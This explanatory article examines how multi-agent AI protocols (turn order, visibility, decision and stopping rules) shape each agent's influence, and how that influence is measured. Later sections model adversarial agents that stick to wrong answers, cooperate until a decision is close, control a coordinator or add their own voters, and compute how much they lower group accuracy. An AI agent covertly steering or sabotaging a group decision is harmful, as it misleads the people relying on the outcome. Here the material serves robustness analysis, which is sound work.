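# How interaction protocols shape the influence of individual agents in multi-agent AI systems

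## What is an interaction protocol, and what does it decide?

An interaction protocol is the set of rules that several AI agents follow when they work together on a task. It determines who acts when, who sees what, who may change the shared work, how separate opinions become a decision and when the process stops. Developers write protocols for agents that answer questions, draft and review documents or forecast events. The same agents can reach different results under different protocols.

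A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model run with a role, a memory of the exchange and the ability to send messages or act. The instruction that sets the role can be very short. In AG2's *One Coherent Agent Isn't Enough* (2026), a guide to a software framework for building groups of agents, one demonstration agent has the instruction "You are the skeptic. One short sentence." An agent also doesn't have to be a separate program with its own tools. In the experiments in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026), the three agents were language models in assigned roles, and they communicated only through the protocol.

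*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in multi-agent AI systems, counts a system as multi-agent when it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared storage, a collective decision or delegated work. The participants may all run on the same underlying model, so five copies of one model in five roles count as five participants. A single agent that drafts five answers and chooses one is still one participant, although this differs little from five agents that vote without communicating.

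### Five choices in every protocol

*Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) poses the design problem as "who speaks, when, to whom, and with what context?" A complete protocol must also specify who may change shared work, who decides, and when to stop.

A protocol can have agents answer all at once, in a fixed order, in a random order, or whenever a selector calls on them. An early speaker can frame the question for those who follow, while a late speaker can respond to everyone without facing a reply. Some protocols also restrict who may speak. In one of Zargari Marandi's protocols, a separate judge model ranks the agents after a round, and the ranking influences the next speaking order and silences the lowest-ranked agent.

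Visibility determines whose messages reach whom. An agent whose messages everyone can read may sway the whole group, while an agent in a chain depends on its neighbour to pass its point along. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for experiments on agent discussions, reports a 2024 comparison of the two arrangements on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning. Groups with full visibility reached majority agreement after 1.75 turns on average, and groups in a chain after 2.61. The faster groups were no more accurate, scoring 60.8% against 62.9%, a difference within the spread between repeated runs.

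A protocol also decides what each agent can write or change. In a chat, an agent can only add messages, but in a shared document or program it may also be allowed to overwrite and delete. An agent with that right can remove a contribution that agents without it could only object to.

The decision rule turns individual positions into a group decision. A majority vote gives each agent an equal say, and unanimity gives each agent a veto. If a judge decides, the other agents influence the decision only as far as their arguments persuade the judge.

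The stopping rule may end the discussion after a set number of rounds, at a time limit, when the agents agree, or when one agent decides to end it. An agent with that power can end the discussion while its own answer is ahead.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses a finer division, with seven parts. It adds the agents, with the format of their inputs and outputs, and a policy for failures such as timeouts or persistent disagreement. It also separates authority from communication links. Two groups can have identical links and still differ in who accepts intermediate work and who commits the final answer, so a diagram of the links is a poor guide to who has influence.

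### The main families of protocol

In voting, agents answer separately and a rule counts the answers. In peer discussion, agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, even when the agents aren't told to take opposing sides. In judged debate, agents are assigned opposing sides and a separate judge decides between them. In joint editing, several agents change one text or program. A blackboard is a shared store where agents post partial results that others read and build on.

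Peer discussion can be simultaneous or sequential. In a simultaneous round, all agents answer at once and see only the answers from earlier rounds. In a sequential (or round-robin) round, they answer in turn, and each sees the answers already given. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran both forms on the same material in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ending each discussion when the agents agreed or after four rounds.

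The table gives typical settings for each family. Individual systems depart from them.

| Family | Who acts when | What an agent sees | What it may change | How the group decides | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | All at once | The question | Its own vote | Majority or another count | After the count |
| Peer discussion, simultaneous | All at once, in rounds | Earlier rounds | Its own answer | Agreement or a final vote | Agreement or round limit |
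| Peer discussion, sequential | In turn, in rounds | Earlier rounds and answers so far in this one | Its own answer | Agreement or a final vote | Agreement or round limit |
| Judged debate | Opposing sides, in turn or at once | The other side's arguments | Its own argument | The judge's ruling | Round limit or ruling |
| Joint editing | In turn or at will | The shared text | The shared text | The text that stands at the end, or a reviewer's approval | Approval or time limit |
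| Blackboard | Whenever an agent can contribute | The shared store | Entries in the store | A solution assembled from the entries | A complete solution or time limit |

Working systems mix these freely. Becker and colleagues treat the form of discussion and the decision rule as separate parts, and their demonstration offers four of each. With three ways to assign personas and three response styles, that gives 144 combinations. Even their "voting" setting includes discussion. The agents discuss for three rounds by default and then vote, and if the vote is tied, they discuss and vote again. In one of the AG2 examples, a researcher agent lists facts and a writer turns them into a draft. A reviewer, the only agent that can declare the text finished, then either returns the draft or approves it, which ends the process.

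### What agent frameworks do by default

Few developers write a protocol from nothing. They start from a framework, and its defaults settle much of the procedure for them.

AutoGen, Microsoft's earlier framework, has a pattern called group chat, in which all agents write into one thread and a manager picks the next speaker. AG2's documentation for this pattern, *GroupChat*, lists rotation, random choice and selection by a human as options. In the default setting, "auto", the manager gives the conversation to a language model, which names the next speaker. If the model fails to name exactly one agent after its retries, the turn passes to the next agent in the list. The model chooses using short descriptions of the agents, so a description's wording may affect how often that agent speaks. AG2's reference page gives a default limit of ten rounds.

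That package is now in maintenance mode, according to AG2's *Orchestration Patterns*. In the current version of group discussion, the agent that opens the channel speaks first, the others follow in a fixed rotation, and the software rejects messages sent out of turn. AG2's *Discussion* lists rotation as the only order available, and the channel stays open until the application, a participant or a time limit closes it. According to AG2's *Adapters Overview*, each agent by default sees a windowed summary instead of the full transcript. The window for a group of five is ten recent messages, so an argument from the opening round may no longer be directly visible.

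Microsoft has moved its own development to Agent Framework, which Microsoft (2026) calls the successor to AutoGen and another framework, Semantic Kernel. In its group chat, an orchestrator passes every message to all the agents and selects the next speaker. Microsoft's documentation doesn't specify a default speaking order; the developer supplies a rotation, a selection function or an agent that chooses. One code sample ends the chat as soon as a named reviewer's latest message contains the word "approve", even if the message is "I cannot approve this".

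A protocol can also concentrate authority in a single agent. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a pattern called magentic, in which a manager agent draws up the plan, assigns the work, checks progress and writes the final answer. The developer caps the number of rounds and restarts.

### Being right, being persuasive and being well placed

An agent's influence is how much the group's outcome changes when that agent's behaviour or opinion changes. Researchers measure it in several ways. Influence has three sources, and an agent can have one without the others. The agent may be right, and the others may adopt its correct answer or decisive evidence once they have read it. It may be persuasive because its answer sounds confident and expert, whether or not the answer is correct. Or the procedure may give it a favoured position, such as the last turn,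 the chair or the tie-break.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that an agent can be more accurate than the others without having more influence. They gave five agents, all running on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, different parts of a hospital patient's record and asked them to predict the patient's situation at discharge from four options. The agent with the summary of the hospital stay was right in 60.8% of cases on its own, while the other four were right in between 33.7% and 41.2%. A majority vote of all five was right in 47.2% of cases, because all votes counted equally and the four poorly informed agents could outvote the one with the best evidence.

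Discussion changed that result, and the size of the change depended on the rules. The group scored 57.8% with a fixed speaking order, 50.7% with simultaneous rounds and 45.2% with a random order. The model and the evidence stayed the same throughout. However, a fixed order also keeps the best-informed agent in the same position, so part of the fixed order's advantage may come from the particular order used.

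Not every study finds gaps that large. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran five protocols with Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 prediction-market questions, mostly in groups of three, and no difference between two protocols survived correction for multiple comparisons. Their sample was small, since they estimated that detecting a modest difference in forecasting score would take about 350 questions per protocol. They also gave every agent access to the same information, so no agent held a crucial fact that the others lacked, and the choice of protocol had less room to affect the results.

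Persuasion depends on the listener as well as the speaker. A listening agent may show inertia, the tendency to repeat its own earlier answer, or conformity, the tendency to adopt an answer because others have given it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from an online forum. In simultaneous rounds between pairs of models, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while the other two models revised theirs in 28% to 41%. In sequential rounds, however, GPT-4.1 was one of the two highly conforming models, so the simultaneous results alone would have made it look stubborn.

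Favoured positions are often harder to spot, because the rules that create them can look like routine procedure. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes two such positions in an early version of the MALLM software. Under its consensus rules, once enough agents in a row have agreed, the last agent writes the group's answer. Under its voting rules, if the agents reach the round limit without a result, the first agent's solution stands. Both privileges depend on an agent's place in the list, regardless of the quality of its answer.

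### Honest, mistaken and adversarial agents

An honest agent reports the answer that its own work and the group's discussion support. A mistaken agent is an honest agent whose answer is wrong. An adversarial agent tries to make the group decide wrongly or fail to decide. Distributed computing, the study of separate computers that have to act as one system, uses the broader term "Byzantine agent" for an agent that may behave in any way, including deceptively.

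On a single question, a mistaken agent and an adversarial one can send the same message, and a vote counts both the same way. Over many questions, their behavior differs. The mistaken agent is sometimes right, and a good argument may persuade it when it is wrong, while the adversarial agent can stick to a wrong answer whatever the others present, or cooperate until a decision is close.

An adversary's power also depends on which part of the system it controls. Yang and colleagues distinguish an adversary that controls a participating agent from one that controls shared components, such as the coordinator or the data store. When an agent serves as the coordinator, as in the magentic pattern, an adversary that controls it has both kinds of control.

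### An example with five agents

Suppose five agents must choose between answers A and B. A is correct, but no agent can check this, and each agent is right 70% of the time when working alone. If their errors are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability that exactly *k* of the five start out favouring A as C(5, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(5−*k*), where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of five.

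| Agents who start with A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 16.8% | 36.0% | 30.9% | 13.2% | 2.8% | 0.2% |

Language models are unlikely to make fully independent errors, because agents that share a model, training data or sources tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all five agents are right together 70% of the time and wrong together the other 30%, so the group is no more accurate than any one of its members.

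If the five agents make errors independently, they start with a three-to-two split in 44% of cases. In one such split, agents 1, 2 and 3 favour A and agents 4 and 5 favour B. A majority vote selects A immediately, while a unanimity rule produces no answer until all five agree. A judge may pick either answer. If the agents are editing a shared document, the result may depend on which of them saves the last change.

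In the example, an adversarial agent now replaces one of the five agents. An honest agent working alone favours B in 30% of cases, while the adversarial agent backs B in every case.

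## How can one agent's influence on a group be measured?

In the five-agent example, the adversarial agent's fixed vote for B does damage only when it changes the group's decision, and a transcript can't show how often that happens. If the agent argues for B and the group chooses B, the others may have followed it or may have favoured B from the start. To measure influence, researchers therefore compare the group's decision with something else, such as the answers the agents gave alone, the votes they could have cast, or the result of another run. They have used different comparisons, so one agent can score high on one measure and low on another.

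### How often the group adopts an agent's answer

The simplest method is to compare the group's answer with the answers that agents give before they talk. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) did this in *When Order Matters* with teams of three agents, two running on a weaker model and one on a stronger model. They first put each question to each model alone. Then the team held a four-round sequential discussion, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. They needed the solo answers because in a sequential discussion only the first speaker's first answer is independent of the others.

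Xu and colleagues kept the questions on which the two models' solo answers differed and the group ended on one of those two answers. An agent's prevail rate is its share of these cases:

prevail rate = cases where the group adopts this agent's solo answer ÷ cases where the group adopts either side's solo answer

Suppose two models' solo answers differ on 110 of 200 questions. The group adopts the stronger model's answer on 54 of them, the weaker model's on 36, and a third answer on 20. The stronger model's prevail rate counts only the 90 questions where the group adopts one of the two solo answers, so it is 54/90, or 60%. Across all 110 disagreements, the group adopts the stronger model's answer only 49% of the time. The 90 questions used for the prevail rate are 45% of the total, about the share that Xu and colleagues had left in their data.

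If answers that match neither side are dropped, the measure misses cases where an agent talks the others out of their position without winning them over to its own. It also misses cases where an agent argues the group out of a shared answer, because questions on which the agents initially agreed are dropped too. The two sides' rates add up to 100% by definition, so they can't both rise.

The rate also needs a baseline. If nobody in these teams ever changed an answer, the two weaker agents would outvote the stronger agent in every disagreement, and the stronger agent's prevail rate would be 0%. A rate of 40% would mean that at least one weaker agent had often changed its answer, though it might have done so without being persuaded. These problems matter less when researchers compare two protocols using the same teams and questions. Xu and colleagues did this for speaking order and found that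 the stronger model prevailed less often when it spoke last.

### How often one vote decides

In a vote without discussion nobody persuades anybody, and influence depends on the decision rule and the other votes. An agent is pivotal if changing its vote would change the result. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the idea of measuring power this way to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist who published it in 1946. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s, and the index now usually carries Banzhaf's name:

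Banzhaf index = combinations of the other agents' votes in which this agent is pivotal ÷ 2^(*n*−1)

Here *n* is the number of agents, and the formula treats every combination of votes as equally likely. With five agents, the other four can vote in 16 ways. Under majority rule, the fifth agent is pivotal when they split two to two, which happens in 6 of the 16. If all five must approve an action, such as merging a change into a program, the fifth agent is pivotal only when the other four all approve, which happens in 1 of the 16.

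So the index is much lower under unanimity, even though any single agent can then block the action. The sociologist James Coleman resolved this in 1971 by measuring two powers separately. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, gives the formulas. Both start from the number of swings, meaning the approving combinations that would fail if this agent withdrew its vote:

power to prevent action = swings ÷ combinations that approve the action

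power to initiate action = swings ÷ combinations that do not approve it

Five agents can vote in 32 ways, which gives these values for each agent:

| Rule | Approving combinations | Swings | Banzhaf index | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 16 | 6 | 6/16 = 0.375 | 6/16 = 0.375 | 6/16 = 0.375 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 1 | 1/16 = 0.0625 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/31 = 0.032 |

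The two powers are equal under majority rule, because half of all combinations of votes approve the action, but they differ widely under unanimity. The Banzhaf index is their harmonic mean, so it doesn't show this difference. Leech stresses that a veto doesn't make its holder a dictator, who would score 1 on both powers.

Some authors rescale the Banzhaf index so that the members' scores add up to 1. Five equal agents then score 0.2 each under both majority and unanimity, which hides the difference between the rules. The same happens with the Shapley–Shubik index, which treats power as a share of a prize that the winners divide. Felsenthal and Machover argue that influence over a decision isn't a fixed quantity to be shared. In one of their examples, a committee needs three approvals to act. When it grows from three voting members to four, each original member's chance of being pivotal rises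 from 1/4 to 3/8, while its share of the total falls from 1/3 to 1/4. A comparison of protocols should therefore use the unscaled Banzhaf index.

The weak point of all these indices is their assumption that each vote is a coin toss. Under that assumption, the chance that one vote decides an election falls in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of voters, *n*, grows. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested this on American and European elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* and found that the chance instead falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. Leech defends the assumption as a description of the rights a rule gives its members, not a prediction of how they vote. That is reasonable for judging a constitution, but a developer with a running system usually wants to predict what its agents will do.

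In a five-agent majority vote between two options, an agent is pivotal, meaning its vote decides the outcome, when the other four split two to two. The probability of this is 37.5% if each agent votes at random. If each agent is independently right 70% of the time, it falls to 6 × 0.7² × 0.3², or 26.5%, and at 90% accuracy it is 4.9%. If the agents always make the same mistakes, no agent is ever pivotal.

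Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a definition that works for any pattern of votes:

power of agent *i* = Pr(group says yes, given that *i* votes yes) − Pr(group says yes, given that *i* votes no)

This formula can mislead when votes are dependent. Five copies of a model that always vote alike would each score 1 on a record of past votes, even though none of them is pivotal. They score 1 because the group's decision always matches each copy's vote. To measure an agent's own effect, an experimenter has to change its vote and leave the other agents unchanged.

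### What changes when an agent is replaced

The same experiment works for any protocol, including those without a vote. The experimenter removes or replaces an agent, or substitutes one of its messages, runs the system again and compares the outcomes:

counterfactual influence = average difference between the original outcome and the outcome after the change

Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the unchanged system has to be rerun too. If the group's answer changes in 30% of reruns with one agent replaced and in 12% of reruns with no replacement, only the extra 18 percentage points are evidence of influence.

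*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to rank agents by influence. Its method, the Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker, applies to workflows in which agents pass work to one another, and it requires access to every agent's output. It first runs a sample request and records which agents act, in what order, and what each produces. For each output, a language model then writes a substitute that is as different as possible but still a valid reply to what the agent received. The workflow is then rerun from that point with the substitute in place.

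To compare texts, CAIR converts them into vectors and takes one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so that similar texts are close to 0. It combines three quantities:

score = 0.6 × (*F* − *a* × *O*) + 0.4 × *W*

*F* is the change in the final output and *O* is the change in the agent's own output. The factor *a* is the share of the workflow's steps still to come, counting the current one. *W* is the number of edits that turn the original sequence of agents into the new one. The subtraction corrects for how much CAIR changed the agent's output. If CAIR changes the second of four outputs, *a* is 3/4. With *F* = 0.5, *O* = 0.4 and no change in the sequence, the score is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.12. The same two changes at the last step would score 0.24, because *a* would be 1/4. The correction therefore gives higher scores to agents that act late.

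Testing such a ranking is difficult because nobody knows the correct one. Giloni and colleagues generated 30 workflows with 230 functions, all running on GPT-4o, and used a second statistical estimate as the reference. For each function, they trained a model on about 150 recorded runs to predict the final output from what each agent had changed. They ranked the agents using SHAP, a standard tool for dividing credit for a prediction among its inputs. CAIR picked the same top agent as this reference in 76.1% of cases. The best baseline, which used only the diagram of connections between agents, did so in 49.3%.

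Most of that advantage came from one type of workflow. Where a router chose between several chains of agents, CAIR matched the reference's top agent in 93.3% of cases and the baseline in none. Where one orchestrator directed everything, both methods always matched the reference's top agent. In fixed chains, the baseline did better, matching it in 48% of cases against CAIR's 35%. These figures measure agreement between two estimates of influence, and the reference may be wrong. Giloni and colleagues had people check functions on which the two rankings differed, and the checkers mostly preferred CAIR's.

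Reruns also take many model calls, about *J*(*J* + 1)/2 per sample request for a workflow with *J* outputs. The longest analysis, with 13 outputs, took 24 minutes, and Giloni and colleagues estimate that 15 requests with 70 outputs each would take about a week. CAIR therefore does the reruns in advance. When a new request arrives, it looks up the ranking for the most similar sample request.

Changing one agent at a time gives misleading results when two agents do the same job. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have both found the decisive fact, and agent 3, the writer, needs it from either of them. Removing agent 1 changes nothing, and neither does removing agent 2, so both score zero. Removing both would ruin the answer. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, handles this by considering every possible group of agents:

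Shapley value of *i* = Σ [|*C*|! × (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*C* with *i*) − *v*(*C*)]

The sum runs over all groups *C* that leave out agent *i*, |*C*| is the number of agents in the group, and *v* is the score the system reaches with only those agents. The result is the average rise in the score when agent *i* joins, taken over every order in which the agents can join one by one. The example has six orders. Agent 1 completes the answer only in the order 3, 1, 2, and agent 2 only in the order 3, 2, 1, so each gets 1/6. The writer gets the remaining 4/6.

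Rerunning a system with every possible group of agents is difficult because the number of groups doubles with each added agent. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that a list of the agents present also doesn't fix the order in which they act, and that later agents may act differently in each rerun.

Jiang and colleagues' alternative needs only one run. A language model takes each part of the final output that earns points and traces it back to the agents whose contributions it depended on. If agent B found the evidence and agent E wrote the answer from it, each gets half the credit, and an agent that only added an unneeded rewording gets none. In a medical question-answering workflow with three agents, the method used 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every group of agents. Its rankings had a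 correlation of 0.814 with those from the exhaustive tests, where 1 means the same order. The method depends on the language model's judgement of which message supported which, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that there is a single correct trace.

### How much weight an opinion has in the long run

Reruns show that an agent had an effect, but they don't explain how its opinion spread. For that, researchers use a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each agent has a belief, such as the probability that answer A is correct. In every round it replaces this belief with a weighted average of its own and the others' beliefs. As Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, write it:

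*p*(*t*) = *T* × *p*(*t* − 1)

Here *p*(*t*) is the list of beliefs after round *t*, and each row of the table *T* contains the weights one agent gives to everyone, adding up to 1. If every agent can reach every other, directly or through others, and the beliefs don't oscillate, the group settles on a consensus that is a weighted average of the starting beliefs. The long-run weights in this average, *s*, satisfy *s* = *s* × *T* and add up to 1, and are known as the principal left eigenvector of *T*. An agent's long-run weight is high when agents with high long-run weights listen to it.

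Suppose that in a group of three agents, agent 1 gives its own belief a weight of 0.8 and each of the others' beliefs 0.1, while each of the others gives agent 1's belief a weight of 0.3. Agent 1's long-run weight satisfies *s*₁ = 0.8*s*₁ + 0.3(1 − *s*₁), so *s*₁ is 0.6. If the other two treat each other alike, each has a long-run weight of 0.2. If the three agents start with beliefs of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the group ends at 0.44, while the plain average is 0.60.

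If agent 1 never revises, its weight on itself is 1 and the equation gives *s*₁ = 1. The group then ends at agent 1's starting belief of 0.2. This holds for any positive weight the others give agent 1, as long as they keep averaging. But real discussions stop after a few rounds. If the others give agent 1 a weight of 0.3, they move 66% of the way to its position in three rounds. At a weight of 0.01, they move 3% of the way. The long-run weight *s*₁ is 1 in both cases, so it can greatly overstate an agent's influence by the time the discussion stops.

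A bigger problem is that language models may not average at all. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), the agents' prompts included the others' opinions, weighted according to a fixed table of influence. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) describes those results as largely fitting a variant called the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each agent also keeps returning to its starting opinion.

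Pokharel and Dantu found that averaging fit much less well when they let agents weigh the messages themselves. They ran groups of three on ten medical diagnosis cases for five rounds, with each agent reading one neighbour, using Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. Averaging explained 12% to 30% of the variation in round-to-round changes in the data used to fit it, and 5% to 13% in held-out runs. In 77% of the Llama runs, at least one agent's probability for the correct diagnosis rose more than ten points above the highest starting value in the group, which averaging cannot produce. This happened in about 25% of runs with the other two models.

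They explain this by a hidden anchor, an internal opinion that pulls on an agent whatever its neighbours write. Adding an anchor clearly improved predictions of unseen runs only for Llama, so it may be specific to that model. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) reports broader evidence for a shared pull, from networks of Qwen, Llama and Gemma agents discussing contested topics. Including a pull towards an opinion that depended on the model and topic reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

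In the equations, a pull toward a built-in opinion works like an extra member that never revises its opinion. If every agent gives 0.8 of its weight to the discussion and 0.2 to the same built-in opinion, the group ends at that opinion regardless of where anyone started. It would be wrong to credit the outcome to the most talkative agent. Putting beliefs into words can add another error. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of four models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in which agents that only averaged opinions could compound small distortions into a confident but wrong consensus. Agents anchored to their starting opinions drifted much less.

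### How many independent opinions remain

Influence also reduces the value of agreement. Five agents that reach the same answer separately provide more evidence than five that have copied one another. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measure this for groups of three. For a group of *n* agents the formula is:

effective independent voters = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

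Here *r* is the correlation of the agents' correctness. It is 1 if they are always right or wrong together and 0 if their errors are independent. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If one score has variance σ², the average of *n* independent scores has variance σ²/*n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the average of *n* correlated scores has the same variance as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Five agents with *r* = 0.5 therefore count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent voters. If *r* is negative, meaning that some agents tend to be right when others are wrong, the result exceeds the number of agents.

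The number describes the whole group and doesn't show who influenced whom. *r* is 1 whether four agents copy the fifth or all five find the same proof separately. Shared training data and a mix of easy and hard questions can each raise *r* too. Batra and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the same agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. The groups that discussed their answers, all on small open models, ended with close to one effective voter, well below the control. The measure also needs questions with known answers, and it counts two agents with different wrong answers as failing together, even though their votes would go to different answers.

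### Influence, accuracy and harm

A high score on any of these measures can occur with either good or bad decisions. In the DeGroot model, if everyone listens only to one agent, the group adopts that agent's initial belief, right or wrong. Golub and Jackson prove that when initial beliefs are independent and unbiased, large groups settle on the truth only if the most influential member's weight shrinks towards zero as the group grows. In Pokharel and Dantu's experiment, the Llama groups changed their opinions the most and were the least accurate, choosing the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other groups.

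To relate an agent's influence to the group's accuracy, an experimenter has to count the wrong decisions it corrects separately from the correct decisions it makes wrong. An agent that corrects 15 of every 100 decisions and makes another 15 wrong changes 30 decisions but leaves accuracy the same.

The harm an agent can do is not proportional to its influence. Giloni and colleagues applied toxicity filters only to the half of the agents that CAIR ranked as most influential. Compared with filtering every model call, this cut running time by 27.7% and made the filters 4.8% less effective on average. The loss was 13.2% in workflows with an orchestrator, so the lower-ranked agents there were not harmless. Jiang and colleagues likewise found agents that contributed little to the result but could do great damage when they failed. For example, an agent that only passes on a file adds nothing of its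 own, but it can do damage by passing on the wrong file.

The prevail rate is a poor measure of an adversarial agent's influence because it leaves out every case that ends without a decision or with a third answer, and either outcome may suit the adversary. Coleman's two powers are useful for a first look at a voting rule because they separate an adversary's power to block an action from its power to force one through. However, they leave out persuasion and assume random votes.

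Replacement is the best fit, provided the comparison is with an honest agent in the same position:

harm = Pr(bad outcome with the adversarial agent) − Pr(bad outcome with an honest agent in its place)

In the five-agent example with independent errors, a majority of honest agents is right 83.7% of the time. Replacing one of them with an agent that always votes for B lowers this to 65.2%, a loss of 18.5 points. The fifth vote is pivotal only when the other four agents are evenly split, which happens in 26.5% of cases, and an honest fifth agent would have voted for A in 70% of those. Four honest agents who settle ties by a coin toss are right 78.4% of the time, so the loss measured against that group is 13.2 points. A figure for harm therefore means little unless the experimenter states what replaced the adversary in the comparison.

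Wrong decisions and failures to decide need to be counted separately, because a protocol can reduce one by allowing more of the other. The results also depend on which adversarial behaviour is tested. CAIR's substitute outputs are valid replies that weren't designed to do damage, so its scores don't show what a deliberate attacker could achieve. A tester can try several kinds of adversarial behaviour and report the most harmful, but that gives only a lower limit on the possible harm, since another attacker may find something worse.

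## How much can one agent change the result of a vote?

When agents vote without discussion, an adversarial agent can do harm only through its own ballot, and the harm is easy to calculate if the honest agents' errors are independent. In the five-agent example, where A is correct and each honest agent is right 70% of the time, one agent that always votes for B leaves A needing three votes from the other four. More generally, if *a* of *n* agents always vote for B, *n* is odd and each honest agent is right with probability *p*:

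majority accuracy = Σ C(*n* − *a*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *a* − *k*)

The sum runs over *k*, the number of honest agents that vote for A, from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n* − *a*.

| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, five agents | 83.7% | 65.2% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Accuracy, eleven agents | 92.2% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 55.2% |

A single adversarial agent makes the group of five less accurate than one honest agent working alone. If two of the five are adversarial, the vote is correct only when all three honest agents are right, which has a probability of 0.7³, or 34.3%. In the group of eleven, one adversarial agent lowers accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 18.5 in the group of five.

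Larger groups are harder for adversarial agents to sway, even when the adversarial share is similar. Two adversarial agents among eleven (18%) leave accuracy at 73.0%, while one among five (20%) leaves it at 65.2%. In a very large group, the majority is almost always right as long as the honest agents' correct votes make up more than half of the total. If *f* is the adversarial share and *p* is the probability that an honest agent is right, the condition is (1 − *f*) × *p* > 1/2. The group can therefore tolerate an adversarial share of up to 28.6% when honest agents are right 70% of the time, but only 16.7% when they are right 60% of the time.

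Requiring more approvals makes it harder for one agent to get a bad proposal passed. Suppose five agents vote on whether to approve a change to a program, and each honest agent judges the change correctly 70% of the time. If one agent always approves, a majority vote passes a bad change 34.8% of the time. Requiring four approvals reduces this to 8.4%. However, under the four-approval rule, five honest agents pass a good change only 52.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% under majority rule.

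### When agents make the same mistakes

Copies of one model don't make independent errors. In a simple mathematical model of this, all the honest agents give the same answer on 40% of questions, and that answer is right 70% of the time. On the other 60%, they are right or wrong independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then 0.4.

| | Independent errors | Correlation 0.4 | Identical answers |
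|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest agents | 83.7% | 78.2% | 70% |
| Five agents, one adversarial | 65.2% | 67.1% | 70% |
| Eleven honest agents | 92.2% | 83.3% | 70% |
| Eleven agents, one adversarial | 85.0% | 79.0% | 70% |

Correlation makes the adversarial agent's vote matter less, because honest agents that vote as a bloc can outvote it. But correlation also removes most of the benefit of adding agents. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, its error rate approaches the probability that a shared cause pushes the agents' chance of being right below one half. Here that probability is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, so no number of agents can raise accuracy above 88%. An adversary can also exploit shared weaknesses without controlling any agent. If one misleading source fools every copy of the model, the adversary wins all their votes.

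A correlation of 0.4 between models' errors is realistic even when the models come from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation with independent errors, the vote was right roughly 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be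 defensible readings.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Running one model several times helps even less. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, the errors of three calls had a correlation of 0.96. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, little better than a single call, compared with 64.9% for independent calls. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each copy a different method for solving the problem didn't fix this on competition mathematics.

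### Who gets to vote

The calculations so far assume a fixed number of adversarial agents, but in some systems new agents can join. If an adversary adds two voters of its own to five honest agents, A needs four of the seven votes to win, and accuracy falls from 83.7% to 52.8%. With four added voters, accuracy falls to 16.8%, and with six, the adversary has a majority.

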